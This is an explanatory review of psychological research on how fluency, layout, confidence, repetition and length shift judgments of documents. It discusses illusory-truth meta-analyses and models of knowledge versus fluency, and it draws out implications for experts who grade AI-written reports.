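# How fluency, appearance, confidence and length affect judgments of documents, and what this implies for experts grading AI-written work

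## What are processing fluency and the halo effect?

For about a century, psychologists and education researchers have studied how ratings of a text or its author change when the text reads easily, looks neat, sounds certain or runs long. They explain many of their results with two ideas. Processing fluency is how easy it feels to read, see or understand something. The halo effect occurs when a good or bad impression of one quality raises or lowers ratings of separate qualities. Both matter to anyone who asks professionals to compare documents, as AI developers now do to find out how well their models write reports and slide decks.

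Suppose an accountant receives two anonymous reports on whether a client should lease or buy its delivery vans. Both have the same figures, the same recommendation and the same small mistake about tax relief. Report A is four pages of plain paragraphs and concludes that leasing is probably cheaper. Report B covers the same material in nine pages, with headings and a shaded summary table, and concludes that leasing is clearly the right choice. The accountant has to say which report is better, and picks B.

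Several things could have led the accountant to that choice. The table may have saved time, which is a real merit in a client report. Easy reading may have made the reasoning seem sounder than it was. A good impression of the layout may have raised the accountant's opinion of the tax work. The accountant may also have mistaken the firm tone for knowledge and the extra five pages for thoroughness. A presentation effect is a change in a text's score caused by its form while its content stays the same, whichever of these causes is responsible.

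### How a feeling of ease becomes a judgment

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, define processing fluency as the subjective experience of ease in processing a stimulus, which can be anything a person perceives. An older definition, in *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences* (2002), refers to the speed and accuracy of processing. Speed and felt ease usually go together, but a reader who expected an easier page can read it quickly and still find it difficult, and the feeling matters more for judgments than the speed does.

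Perceptual fluency is the part of ease of processing that comes from physical features such as contrast, typeface or legibility. The rest comes from meaning (a coherent argument, a familiar topic, a word that fits its sentence) and from repetition, since people take in a statement more easily the second time. Reber and Unkelbach note that people seem unable to separate these sources, and have the same feeling of ease whether it came from black type on white paper or from a well-built argument.

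The headings and the table in Report B make it quick to take in, and the accountant probably gives this ease no further thought. Judging whether the reasoning is sound is harder, because checking it would mean redoing the calculation. So the accountant takes the ease as a sign that the argument is not muddled, knowing from experience that muddled arguments are hard to follow. Psychologists call rough everyday beliefs like this naive theories, and *When Fluency Signals Truth* (Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless, 2014) describes them as the likely link between the experience of ease and the judgment that follows.

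The ease was real, and the belief about muddled arguments is broadly correct. But the accountant credited the argument with ease that came from the table, a mistake psychologists call misattribution. If this account is right, a reader who knows where the ease came from should stop using it as evidence about the content. Scholl and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in support. Participants judged their own assertiveness by how easily they could think of examples of it, but stopped doing so once they attributed the ease to something unrelated.

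Experience can also weaken people's reliance on fluency. In experiments by Scholl and colleagues, participants judged trivia statements shown in strong or weak colour contrast. They relied on legibility less when feedback had shown it to be a poor guide than when feedback had shown it to be a good one. Reber and Unkelbach report that the inference can even reverse, with people treating easy reading as a sign of falsehood after practising on statements where only the false ones were easy to read. Professional graders seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells them afterwards which report was better.

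### When ease is worth trusting

Judging whether a statement is true by how easy it is to process can be reasonable. Much of the debate about this concerns the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer after having met it before. In the *Peer Review File* for a 2026 meta-analysis (a statistical summary that pools earlier studies) of that effect, a referee objected to treating every inference from ease to truth as a misattribution. Ease does go with coherence, with fit to what a person already knows and with agreement among other people. The referee saw the problem as readers' insensitivity to where the ease comes from.

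Reber and Unkelbach put the case for trusting ease as a calculation. Let t be the share of true statements among those a person has met before, and j the share of those statements that the person judges true. If the person has no other way of telling true from false, the proportion of correct judgments is

t × j + (1 − t) × (1 − j).

In one experiment, participants judged about 60% of repeated statements true. Suppose 90% of the statements people meet are true. Out of 100 statements, a person who accepts 60% of true and false ones alike correctly accepts 54 of the 90 true ones and correctly rejects 4 of the 10 false ones. That is 58 correct judgments, compared with 50 for guessing. The figure would be 60 if all the statements were true and 40 if none were. Reber and Unkelbach think the real share of true statements is high, because speakers mostly say what they believe, and because a fact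 has one true version and many possible false ones, so people should meet the true version more often.

This result is weaker than it looks because the calculation assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. Ease then doesn't help tell them apart, and the 58% depends entirely on the high share of true statements. A person who answered "true" every time would be right 90% of the time. The argument also covers only statements a person has already encountered. One reviewer, whose figures Reber and Unkelbach give in a footnote, instead considered all possible statements and assumed that one in a thousand was true. On those figures, a statement that is easy to process has only about a one-in-four chance of being true.

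Ease of reading is a sign of quality only if good reports read more easily than bad ones. Suppose half of all reports are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones read easily but only 40% of the unsound ones do. Two in three of the easy-to-read reports are then sound, so ease is a decent guide. If 80% of the unsound reports also read easily, only half of the easy-to-read reports are sound, and ease is no evidence of quality. Human writers plausibly resemble the first case, because people who have not understood a problem often write about it badly. A language model that produces smooth sentences and tidy tables whether or not its figures are right would be closer to the second.

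Prior knowledge also seems to affect how easy a statement is to read. In *Truth feels easy*, a set of five experiments with 712 participants in total, people found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. There was no such difference when they didn't know whether the statements were true. If this holds generally, ease of reading is least helpful for judging truth when readers lack the relevant knowledge, which is when they most need help.

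### The halo effect and the confidence heuristic

Processing fluency is how easy a document feels to read. A halo effect occurs when an impression of a document affects ratings of unrelated qualities. Almost any impression can have this effect, including one created by a handsome cover, a well-known logo or a spelling mistake in the first line. A slide deck with beautiful design and tiny type could both lose marks through low fluency and gain them through a halo effect.

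*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) distinguishes a weak form of the effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people who like someone assume the best about qualities they have not seen. For example, an accountant might assume that the tax relief in Report B is right, without checking it, because the report looks professional. In the strong form, the overall impression changes people's ratings of qualities they can see, as when an accountant checks the same sums in both reports and still rates B's as more careful.

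Nisbett and Wilson tested the strong form of the halo effect on 118 students. Each student watched one of two interviews with the same instructor, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version rated his looks, mannerisms and accent as more appealing. Other students, who watched the two interviews without sound, rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically. Most of the students asked denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

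Correlated ratings do not prove a halo effect, because the qualities being rated may themselves be correlated. For example, careful people may both check their sums and align their tables. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) distinguishes true halo, a real correlation between qualities, from illusory halo, which exists only in the ratings. Researchers had so much difficulty separating the two that the article proposes a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. A convincing test has to change one thing, such as the layout, and keep everything else the same.

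The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking a speaker's or writer's expressed certainty as a sign of knowledge. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* that it works between people who share an interest in the right answer and sound as sure as their knowledge warrants. They expect it to have the most influence where arguments are hard to formulate.

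### Judges, blind comparisons and bias

Much depends on who is judging. A lay judge has no special knowledge of the subject. Lay judges are often students or online participants, like the people in the experiments above. A trained rater has learned to score texts with a rubric, a written list of criteria, but need not be an expert in their subject. For example, a teacher who marks history essays by rubric may know the rubric far better than the history. A domain expert works in the document's profession or discipline. The same person can be a different kind of judge for different documents, so the accountant is a domain expert on the van report but would be a lay judge of a report on heart surgery.

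In blinded pairwise grading, a judge sees two unlabelled pieces of work for the same task and says which is better. The accountant did this, as do the professionals who grade work for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of workplace tasks. Blinding keeps the judge from relying on an author's name or on knowing that a machine did the writing, but it doesn't hide layout, tone or length.

Seeing two documents side by side may strengthen the influence of fluency. Reber and Unkelbach report that fluency affects judged truth most when a statement is surprisingly easy to process after a run of moderately easy ones. The referee in the *Peer Review File* points out that the illusory truth effect is larger when people judge a mix of repeated and new claims than when they judge only repeated ones. A plain report could therefore make a formatted one feel easier to read by contrast. But a judge who notices that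 the two differ mainly in layout can allow for it. These experiments tested single sentences, so they cannot show which tendency would be stronger with whole reports.

Even a proven effect of layout on grades is not necessarily a mistake, because layout may be part of the quality being graded. Testing specialists call the quality an assessor wants to measure the construct. A feature is construct-relevant if it is part of that quality, and an irrelevant feature that changes the score is a bias. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls this distortion construct-irrelevant variance and concedes that deciding what counts as irrelevant is "tricky and contentious". For example, he says skill in communicating mathematical ideas might well be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of "mathematical power", a broader ability in the standards of the National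 Council of Teachers of Mathematics. He also describes the opposite fault, construct underrepresentation, in which an assessment leaves out part of the quality it should cover.

The accountant's preference for Report B is a bias if the client only wants to know whether the tax treatment is correct. If the client has to present the recommendation to a board, the summary table is part of the job, and a grader who ignored it would be marking too narrowly. In either case, a good grader should mark the report down where it uses "clearly" but the figures only support "probably".

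### Reading d, g, r and r squared

The effect size d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average. Suppose one group of accountants gives Report A an average mark of 60 out of 100, another group gives Report B an average of 65, and the standard deviation in each group is 10 points. Then d = (65 − 60) / 10 = 0.5. If the marks follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen mark for B is higher than a randomly chosen mark for A about 64% of the time, so this effect is noticeable but far from decisive. With a standard deviation of 20, the same 5-point gap would give a d of only 0.25. Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples, which make d slightly too large. With ten accountants in each group, a d of 0.5 becomes a g of 0.48.

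A correlation, r, describes how closely two measurements go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose that length and mark correlate at r = 0.6 in a pile of essays, and that the marks have a standard deviation of 10 points. An essay one standard deviation longer than average then has an expected mark 6 points above average. Squaring r gives the share of variance that the two measurements have in common, here 36%. Variance is the standard deviation squared, so the marks have a variance of 100, and length accounts for 36 of it. Because the other 64 remains, predicting each mark from the essay's length would give errors with a standard deviation of 8 points, compared with 10 for guessing the average every time. The correlation also doesn't show that length caused the higher marks. Students who know more may also write more, so r could be 0.6 even if the raters paid no attention to length.

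## Does text that is easier to process seem truer?

Psychologists have mainly made statements easier to process by repeating them, so that they become familiar, or by printing them in a colour that stands out from the background. The evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer is strong, but the evidence that visibility does so has become weak. Researchers have often treated the results as one finding, on the theory that ease has the same influence whatever its source. The visibility studies are closer to the situation of a professional who compares a tidy report with a plain one, because a clean layout makes claims easier to see but no more familiar.

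### Repeating a statement

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published one of the first experiments on repetition in 1977. Participants rated the validity of a list of statements, some true and some false. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on the effect, gives "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies" as an example of a false one. Two and four weeks later the same people rated lists that mixed old statements with new ones. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether true or false.

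Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, people read or hear a set of statements, usually trivia that few of them could confirm or deny. In the test phase, they rate the truth of a second set, typically half repeated from the first and half new. The size of the illusory truth effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus the average rating of the new ones.

In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement* (2016), Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello played 113 students a recording with one statement every ten seconds, such as that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed. The students rated how interesting each one was, then judged 20 written statements, half of them repeated from the recording, on a scale from 1 (sure it's false) to 7 (sure it's true). The repeated statements averaged 5.73 and the new ones 4.28. The students leaned towards "true" for 78% of the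 repeated statements and 44% of the new ones.

Most experiments find a smaller difference. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated an average effect of g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

This figure includes a correction for small-study effects, the tendency of small studies to report larger effects than big ones. One cause is that small studies with unimpressive results often stay unpublished. The correction fits a line through the results,

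g = b0 + b1 × v,

where v is the sampling variance of a study's effect, which is large when the study is small. The value b0 is the effect the line predicts for a study so big that v is zero. To take invented figures, suppose that studies with v = 0.05 average g = 0.60 and studies with v = 0.01 average 0.40. The slope is then 5, and the line reaches 0.35 at v = 0. In the real data the uncorrected average was 0.57, as Ye and colleagues report in their supplement. If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.57 means that a randomly chosen repeated statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 66% of the time. At 0.37 the figure is about 60%.

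In the previous meta-analysis, which covered 51 studies (Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke, 2010), the effect was d = 0.50 for comparisons between repeated and new statements. The newer estimate of 0.37 is probably lower because of the correction, since the uncorrected average in the newer data is slightly higher than the old one.

It may not be possible to pool these studies properly. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, set out to update the 2010 analysis but gave up because too many papers left out the numbers needed to calculate an effect size. For 23 of the 51 older studies, Dechêne and her co-authors had estimated a missing standard deviation from the other studies. Henderson and colleagues thought this could bias the average, because studies that report their variances may be more careful than those that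 don't.

Ye and colleagues also filled in missing values, including 136 standard deviations. When they repeated the calculation with the smallest and largest values seen elsewhere, the average effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44, so the effect's existence does not depend on the filled-in values. Its exact size is less certain, partly because the correction for small studies becomes less accurate when results vary as much as these do.

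The true effects vary a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 around the average of 0.37, calculated from the published variance estimates. If they follow a bell curve, about one in five is below zero. Some of this variation comes from differences in procedure. The table gives Ye and colleagues' estimates for the differences that matter most for grading.

| Condition | Number of effects | g | 95% interval |
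|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 309 | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 43 | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| First exposure: passive reading or listening | 73 | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| First exposure: unrelated task | 213 | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| First exposure: judging truth | 78 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| No sign of whether the statement is true | 287 | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| A sign that it is true | 33 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
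| A sign that it is false | 40 | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

People who judge whether a statement is true when they first see it show almost no effect later. A general warning that some statements are false made no reliable difference, but some more specific cues did. The effect was 0.01 when a phrase such as "it is unlikely that" introduced the statement at first exposure, although this estimate is based on only ten effect sizes. Whether a statement was true did not reliably change the size of the effect.

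Graders read in order to judge, so their situation is closest to the row with a g of 0.10. However, Ye and colleagues note that the protection this gives seems to disappear after about two days, which would explain why Hasher and her co-authors found an effect two weeks after asking people to judge validity. A grader who reads a report on Monday and scores it on Thursday might have lost most of the protection.

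A report may also repeat its main finding in the summary, body and conclusion, worded differently each time. The effect of repetition on judged truth was g = 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.36 for word-for-word repeats. The difference was not reliable, but rewording clearly doesn't remove the effect. Two reports on the same task will also share many claims, so whichever one the accountant reads second will contain familiar figures. None of these studies tested whether this familiarity helps the second report, and agreement between two independent reports is also a legitimate reason to believe a figure.

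### Making a statement easier to see

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read, even without repetition. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen in either highly visible colors (blue and red) or moderately visible ones (green, yellow and light blue). Students judged the moderately visible statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the highly visible ones more often.

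*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) reports that text that was easier to process seemed slightly truer (d = 0.13). With an effect of that size, the easier text would seem truer in about 54 of 100 random pairings, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Other estimates vary widely. The paper lists a d of 0.51 from a 2008 experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, and values between 1.09 and 1.65 from a 2007 experiment in which Unkelbach first trained people to connect contrast with truth or falsehood.

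Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce the 2008 result in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They also varied how many statements in a row had the same contrast. Participants read high-contrast statements faster but did not rate them as any truer. A sudden switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read statements did not affect these ratings either. After combining their results with the published studies, they concluded that the effect of colour contrast on truth judgments may be less robust than researchers had thought.

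The speed result rules out the simplest explanation for the failure, that the contrast was too slight to affect reading at all. A defender of the effect could still reply that reading speed is not the same as felt ease, and that participants may not have noticed the difference in their own reading. Screens also vary in online studies, which Aktepe and Heck partly addressed by adding a colour calibration step in one condition.

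In a second experiment, Garcia-Marques and colleagues again found no overall effect of contrast. They asked 62 students to judge 40 new statements in high-contrast or low-contrast colours, and both kinds averaged 4.22 on the 7-point scale. But the effect depended on the instructions. Students told to give their first intuitive answer rated the high-contrast statements, which were easier to read, slightly higher than the low-contrast ones (4.21 against 4.09). Students told to be careful rated them slightly lower (4.23 against 4.33). This reversal was clear only among careful students who did not have to keep a string of characters in mind.

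The researchers suspect that these students noticed the colours, recognised them as a possible source of bias and overcorrected. That is plausible, but each of the four groups had only about 15 students, so the reversal could easily be chance. The same instructions did not reverse the effect of repetition. Careful and undistracted students still rated repeated statements 1.03 points higher than new ones, compared with 1.45 points for the whole sample. They may have regarded repetition as a better reason for belief than colour. A grader might therefore discount a report's better appearance but still be influenced by claims that have become familiar.

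Replications and follow-up studies have found little evidence that changes to wording make statements seem truer. Schmidt (2025), in the doctoral thesis *The Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, made the syntax of statements simpler or more complex. Repetition raised truth ratings as usual, but in the first two experiments syntax had no effect. Schmidt could reconcile this with fluency theory only by assuming that readers had discounted ease of processing as a cue to truth. He regards this as a problem for the theory, since an assumption of that kind can explain away almost any null result. In another thesis, Henderson reports two experiments that tried to replicate an earlier finding that concrete wording makes statements seem truer. Concrete wording had no meaningful effect on truth ratings.

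Repetition makes statements seem truer than visual contrast does, for at least two possible reasons. Silva and colleagues point out that a repeated statement is easier to understand as well as to read, because the reader has already worked out its meaning. Truth depends on meaning, so people may reasonably give more weight to ease of understanding. The other explanation, referential theory, is that people judge a statement true when its parts connect to things they remember and the connections fit together. Hearing a statement once strengthens those connections, but printing it in dark blue doesn't. If either explanation is right, most of the evidence for the illusory truth effect does not apply to typography or layout.

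### Learning to trust or distrust ease

According to the learning account, people take ease as a sign of truth because the two have usually gone together in their experience, so a different experience should produce a different habit. Unkelbach tested this in a 2007 experiment, which Silva and colleagues describe. Participants classified obviously true or false statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and learned after each answer whether they were right. The true statements always appeared in low contrast and the false ones in high contrast. Participants then judged obscure statements without feedback, and they called the hard-to-read ones true more often. The effect extended to repetition, as they also judged new statements truer than ones they had already seen.

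Silva and colleagues tested whether people can unlearn the tendency to believe repeated statements as easily as the tendency to believe high-contrast, easy-to-read ones. In their first experiment, 45 students judged 60 easy statements with feedback. The false statements were the easy-to-read ones for one group and the ones they had already seen for the other. The first group learned to distrust legibility and went on to favour hard-to-read statements when they judged obscure trivia. The second group still favoured repeated statements once the feedback stopped.

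A second experiment, with 53 students, gave one group the reversed training on contrast alone and then varied contrast and repetition together. That group distrusted legible statements but believed repeated ones. Unkelbach's participants had applied what they learned about contrast to repetition, but his final test varied only repetition, so they may have had no chance to distinguish the two kinds of ease.

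In the same experiment, students whose training paired high contrast with truth later favoured high-contrast statements, so contrast could affect judgments in either direction, depending on the training. This may help explain why the effect is so hard to find without training. People seem willing to use legibility as a cue when it has recently been useful, but they may not already have a strong preference for legible text.

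The learning account also assumes that truth and ease go together in everyday life. The five experiments that found known truths easier to read than known falsehoods tested part of this assumption. The result held in a preregistered replication with a large sample. Participants also found correct calculations easier to read and to listen to than incorrect ones. A final experiment found that truth affected ease independently of how familiar the statements were.

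The difference vanished when people did not know the answer, so statements seem to feel easy because the reader believes them. This supports the learning account of where the habit comes from, because people would repeatedly notice that things they know to be true feel easy. It gives much less support to the idea that the habit helps people judge what is true.

### Why mixing easy and hard items increases the effect

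Most repetition experiments ask each person to judge repeated and new statements together. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009), in *Mix me a list*, compared these mixed lists with lists of only repeated or only new statements. Repetition raised truth ratings only when people judged repeated statements alongside new ones.

The usual explanation is that people respond to changes in ease more than to its level. Changes are easier to notice and may be more informative. If every statement on a list feels easy, ease cannot help anyone decide which ones are true. Expectations matter in a similar way. In a 1998 experiment by Whittlesea and Williams, people read out real and invented words, then said which they had seen before. They often thought they had seen "phrawg", which looks difficult but sounds like "frog". They read such words more slowly than real ones, but more easily than the spelling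 had led them to expect.

Mixing repeated and new statements can also lower the ratings of the new ones, because they seem hard to process next to the familiar ones. Suppose people rate a statement 4.0 the first time they see it and 4.4 the second time, but rate new statements on the second list only 3.9. The repeated statement has gained 0.4 points, but the gap on the second list is 0.5. The 2010 meta-analysis found this pattern. The effect was d = 0.39 between first and second exposure to the same statements, and 0.50 between repeated and new statements.

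If the same is true of whole reports, and different accountants each rated only Report A or only Report B, the average ratings might differ less than the accountant's direct comparison suggests. A company that compares AI models by pairwise preference could then see a larger presentation effect than a client who receives only one report.

That prediction has weak support. In the 2026 meta-analysis, only five of the 366 effect sizes come from studies in which separate groups judged repeated and new statements. Their average was g = 0.17, compared with 0.38 when the same people judged both, but the interval ran from −0.28 to 0.61, so separate groups might show no effect or a larger one than usual. For visibility, the evidence came mainly from the 2008 experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, in which high-contrast statements seemed truer only after a run of low-contrast ones, or the reverse.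 Aktepe and Heck failed to reproduce this result.

### How far trivia is from a forty-page report

The studies of repetition closely resemble one another. Henderson and colleagues catalogued 181 of them and found that researchers at Western universities had run them all, mostly with convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit). Most used trivia, repeated it word for word and tested people in a single session after a short delay. The catalogue covers only repetition, but the contrast experiments described here also used short, isolated statements.

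A trivia statement, unlike a forty-page report, has no argument, source or calculation behind it that a participant could inspect. In the contrast experiment by Garcia-Marques and colleagues, students told to answer quickly spent about 6 seconds on each statement, and careful ones about 10. A forty-page report with 400 words to the page takes over an hour to read at ordinary speed, and a grader may spend longer than that checking it. Participants also judge whether one sentence is true, while a grader judges which of two long documents is better, and may prefer a report with a false statement in it because its analysis is more useful.

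Some of these differences could make the effect larger. If polish made every claim in a report seem slightly more credible, the gains would all go in the same direction, whereas random errors of judgment tend to cancel out over many claims. A grader's overall impression could then shift by more than the result for a single sentence suggests. But a long report also gives the grader many better cues than polish, and one obvious mistake could outweigh the whole benefit. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for plain statements (0.41), which may be a sign that people rely less on ease of processing when the material invites suspicion. Ye and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

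The biggest difference between these experiments and professional grading may be how much the judges know. Employers choose professional graders for their knowledge of the subject, whereas experimenters usually choose trivia because participants are unlikely to know the answers and so have little to go on except how a statement feels.

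## Does knowing the subject protect a reader?

Researchers have tested whether knowledge protects readers by repeating statements that people know to be false, and by adding irrelevant technical material to texts that experts read. Psychologists used to assume that ease of processing sways people only when they don't know the answer, so hearing twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean should not convince anyone who knows that the Pacific is larger. If that is right, experiments with obscure trivia exaggerate the danger for professional graders.

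### Repeating known falsehoods

Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted what participants knew. The researchers called this knowledge neglect, a failure to rely on stored knowledge when a statement is easy to process. They sorted statements into known and unknown in two ways, by norms (how many people in an earlier group had answered correctly) and by testing each participant's knowledge after the experiment.

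Later experiments found the same in children and with facts that almost everyone knows. In their review *The illusory truth effect*, Udry and Barber (2024) conclude that repetition increases belief even in claims that are implausible or contradict what people already know.

Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, doubt that participants knew the falsehoods as well as this research assumed. In the 2015 norms, a falsehood counted as known if as few as 60% of the earlier group had answered correctly. The individual knowledge test was also easier than the task it was meant to explain, because it showed participants the true and false versions of a fact together and asked which was right. They only had to recognise "Pacific" as the answer, whereas someone who sees the Atlantic claim alone has to think of the Pacific and notice the conflict.

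### Which comes first, ease or memory?

Fazio and colleagues also asked whether people consult their memory before or after they respond to a feeling of ease. They used a multinomial processing tree, a diagram that splits a judgment into steps and gives each step a probability. K is the chance that a person retrieves the relevant fact and so answers correctly. F is the chance that a person answers "true" because the statement feels easy. G is the chance that a person who has neither the fact nor that feeling guesses "true". Repetition raises F but does not change K or G.

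In the fluency-first model, people who go by ease answer "true" without using what they know. They search their memory only if ease doesn't settle the question, and guess only if the search fails. The chance of calling a false statement true is therefore

F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G.

In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory at the start, and a successful search ends the matter. Ease and guessing affect only the remaining cases, so the chance is

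(1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G].

Suppose an accountant reads a false claim about tax relief and has an 80% chance of recalling the rule that contradicts it (K = 0.8). When unsure, the accountant guesses "true" 40% of the time (G = 0.4). Repeating the claim raises F, the probability of relying on fluency, from 0.1 to 0.3. In the fluency-first model, the accountant's chance of accepting the claim rises from 0.172 to 0.356. In the knowledge-first model, it rises only from 0.092 to 0.116. The table adds a novice who has no chance of recalling the rule and a specialist who has a 95% chance.

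| Reader | Fluency first | Knowledge first |
|---|---|---|
| Novice (K = 0) | 0.460 to 0.580 | 0.460 to 0.580 |
| Accountant (K = 0.8) | 0.172 to 0.356 | 0.092 to 0.116 |
| Specialist (K = 0.95) | 0.118 to 0.314 | 0.023 to 0.029 |

If readers judge by ease before consulting memory, the specialist still makes fewer mistakes than the novice, but repetition raises the specialist's error rate more, by 0.196 compared with 0.120. This is because the novice already accepted the claim almost half the time without repetition, and so had fewer correct answers to lose. If readers consult memory first, repetition adds only 0.006 to the specialist's error rate. The comparison assumes that specialists are as likely as novices to rely on ease, which may not be true.

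Heck and Schmidt (2024), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, distinguish the two models by how repetition affects judgment. In the fluency-first model, repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones, whereas in the knowledge-first model it makes them more inclined to say "true", but only when they lack the knowledge to decide.

Both models give the chance of calling a true statement true as 1 − (1 − F)(1 − K)(1 − G), so judgments of true statements cannot show which model is right. The models differ only on false statements, and they differ most on those that people are very likely to know are false.

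### New evidence for knowledge first

Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better. Shechter and Klauer argue that technical problems put Fazio's version of the knowledge-first model at a disadvantage. F and G appear in that model only as F + (1 − F)G, so their values cannot be estimated separately. For example, F = 0.1 with G = 0.4 gives 0.46, and so does F = 0.4 with G = 0.1. The model also used the same K for true and false statements, although it is probably harder to recall what contradicts a statement than what confirms it.

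Shechter and Klauer corrected both problems and refitted the models to seven data sets from six earlier papers. Neither model clearly fit better. One data set favoured the fluency-first model, another favoured the knowledge-first model, and the evidence that had seemed to show that fluency overrides knowledge was consistent with both.

They then ran two experiments with 324 participants in total. In the first, 198 online participants rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged whether 120 statements were true, half of them repeated. Some of the false statements were plausible and others were so implausible that almost anyone would reject them. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers by d = 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the fluency-first model did not, even when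 the researchers let repetition have a different effect on how easy implausible statements were to process.

Repetition still had a small effect on the implausible falsehoods. This is compatible with knowledge first as long as K is below 1, since a few participants will fail to recall the relevant fact or pay attention. The researchers acknowledge that people seldom judge such obvious falsehoods in real life, but they argue that only unusual cases can distinguish two theories that make the same predictions about ordinary ones. They also acknowledge that participants shown absurd statements may have answered the way they thought the experimenters wanted.

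The second experiment avoided that problem by changing how easily people could recall the knowledge they needed. Before judging a statement, each of 126 students at the University of Freiburg read a helpful or an irrelevant cue. For the false statement that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, the helpful cue was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Students were much better at telling true statements from false ones after helpful cues (d = 4.13) than after irrelevant ones (d = 2.21). If knowledge overrides ease, the helpful cues should have weakened the effect of repetition, but they did not.

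The knowledge-first model still fitted better than the fluency-first one, though a standard test of fit rejected both (p = .001 for knowledge first). Repetition affected true statements (d = 0.50) more than false ones (d = 0.14), the opposite of what both models predict. The fluency-first model did worse mainly because its prediction was more extreme, so the experiment is stronger evidence against that model than for the knowledge-first one.

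Knowledge probably takes priority when people have a clear memory that contradicts a claim. The evidence comes mainly from one experiment with implausible statements, and neither experiment asked participants to judge professional material. The models also treat knowledge as all or nothing, an assumption that Leslie Blaha questioned in a comment on Heck and Schmidt's conference talk. An accountant might only half remember that a tax relief excludes some vehicles.

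### Having knowledge and using it

K is the chance that a person's knowledge decides the answer, so a fact that the person knows but doesn't think of adds nothing to it. Suppose the specialist in the example knows the rule with a probability of 0.95, but while skimming thinks to apply it only half the time. K is then 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Even if knowledge comes first, repetition raises the chance of accepting the false claim from about 0.24 to 0.30, an increase about ten times as large as when the specialist always applied the rule.

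According to *Judging Truth*, a review by Brashier and Marsh, people decide what to believe by assuming that most claims are true, interpreting feelings such as ease, and comparing claims with what they remember. They don't always make that comparison, even when they could, so knowledge neglect may be mostly a failure to check. If so, a reader who intends to check should be less vulnerable to it. Two findings fit this explanation. The repetition effect is tiny among people who judge a claim's truth when they first see it. Repetition also made advertising claims seem truer, but not when people processed them with a focus on accuracy, according to *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, by Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues.

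Grading encourages that focus, but some errors in a professional report don't contradict anything the grader could remember. The accountant may know the tax rules well and still not know whether the client's vans covered 140,000 or 410,000 miles last year. For a claim like that, K is zero until the accountant opens the client's records, so the novice's row in the table applies to the accountant too. Expertise might help indirectly, because an experienced accountant may notice that 410,000 miles is a lot for a small fleet and check it.

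### Irrelevant neuroscience

Experiments that add irrelevant technical material to a text come closer to professional reading than experiments on single sentences, because participants judge an explanation or a summary of research. The best-known series is by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, who published *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* in 2008. Participants read descriptions of psychological phenomena, each with a good or bad explanation, and judged how satisfying the explanation was. Some explanations also contained neuroscience that did nothing to explain the phenomenon.

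*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints one of the items. It describes the curse of knowledge, a bias in which people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The irrelevant addition cites brain scans and attributes the bias to circuits in the frontal lobe.

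Weisberg and her co-authors tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, so taking a class was not enough to protect the students. It did not raise the experts' ratings, and it made good explanations less satisfying to them.

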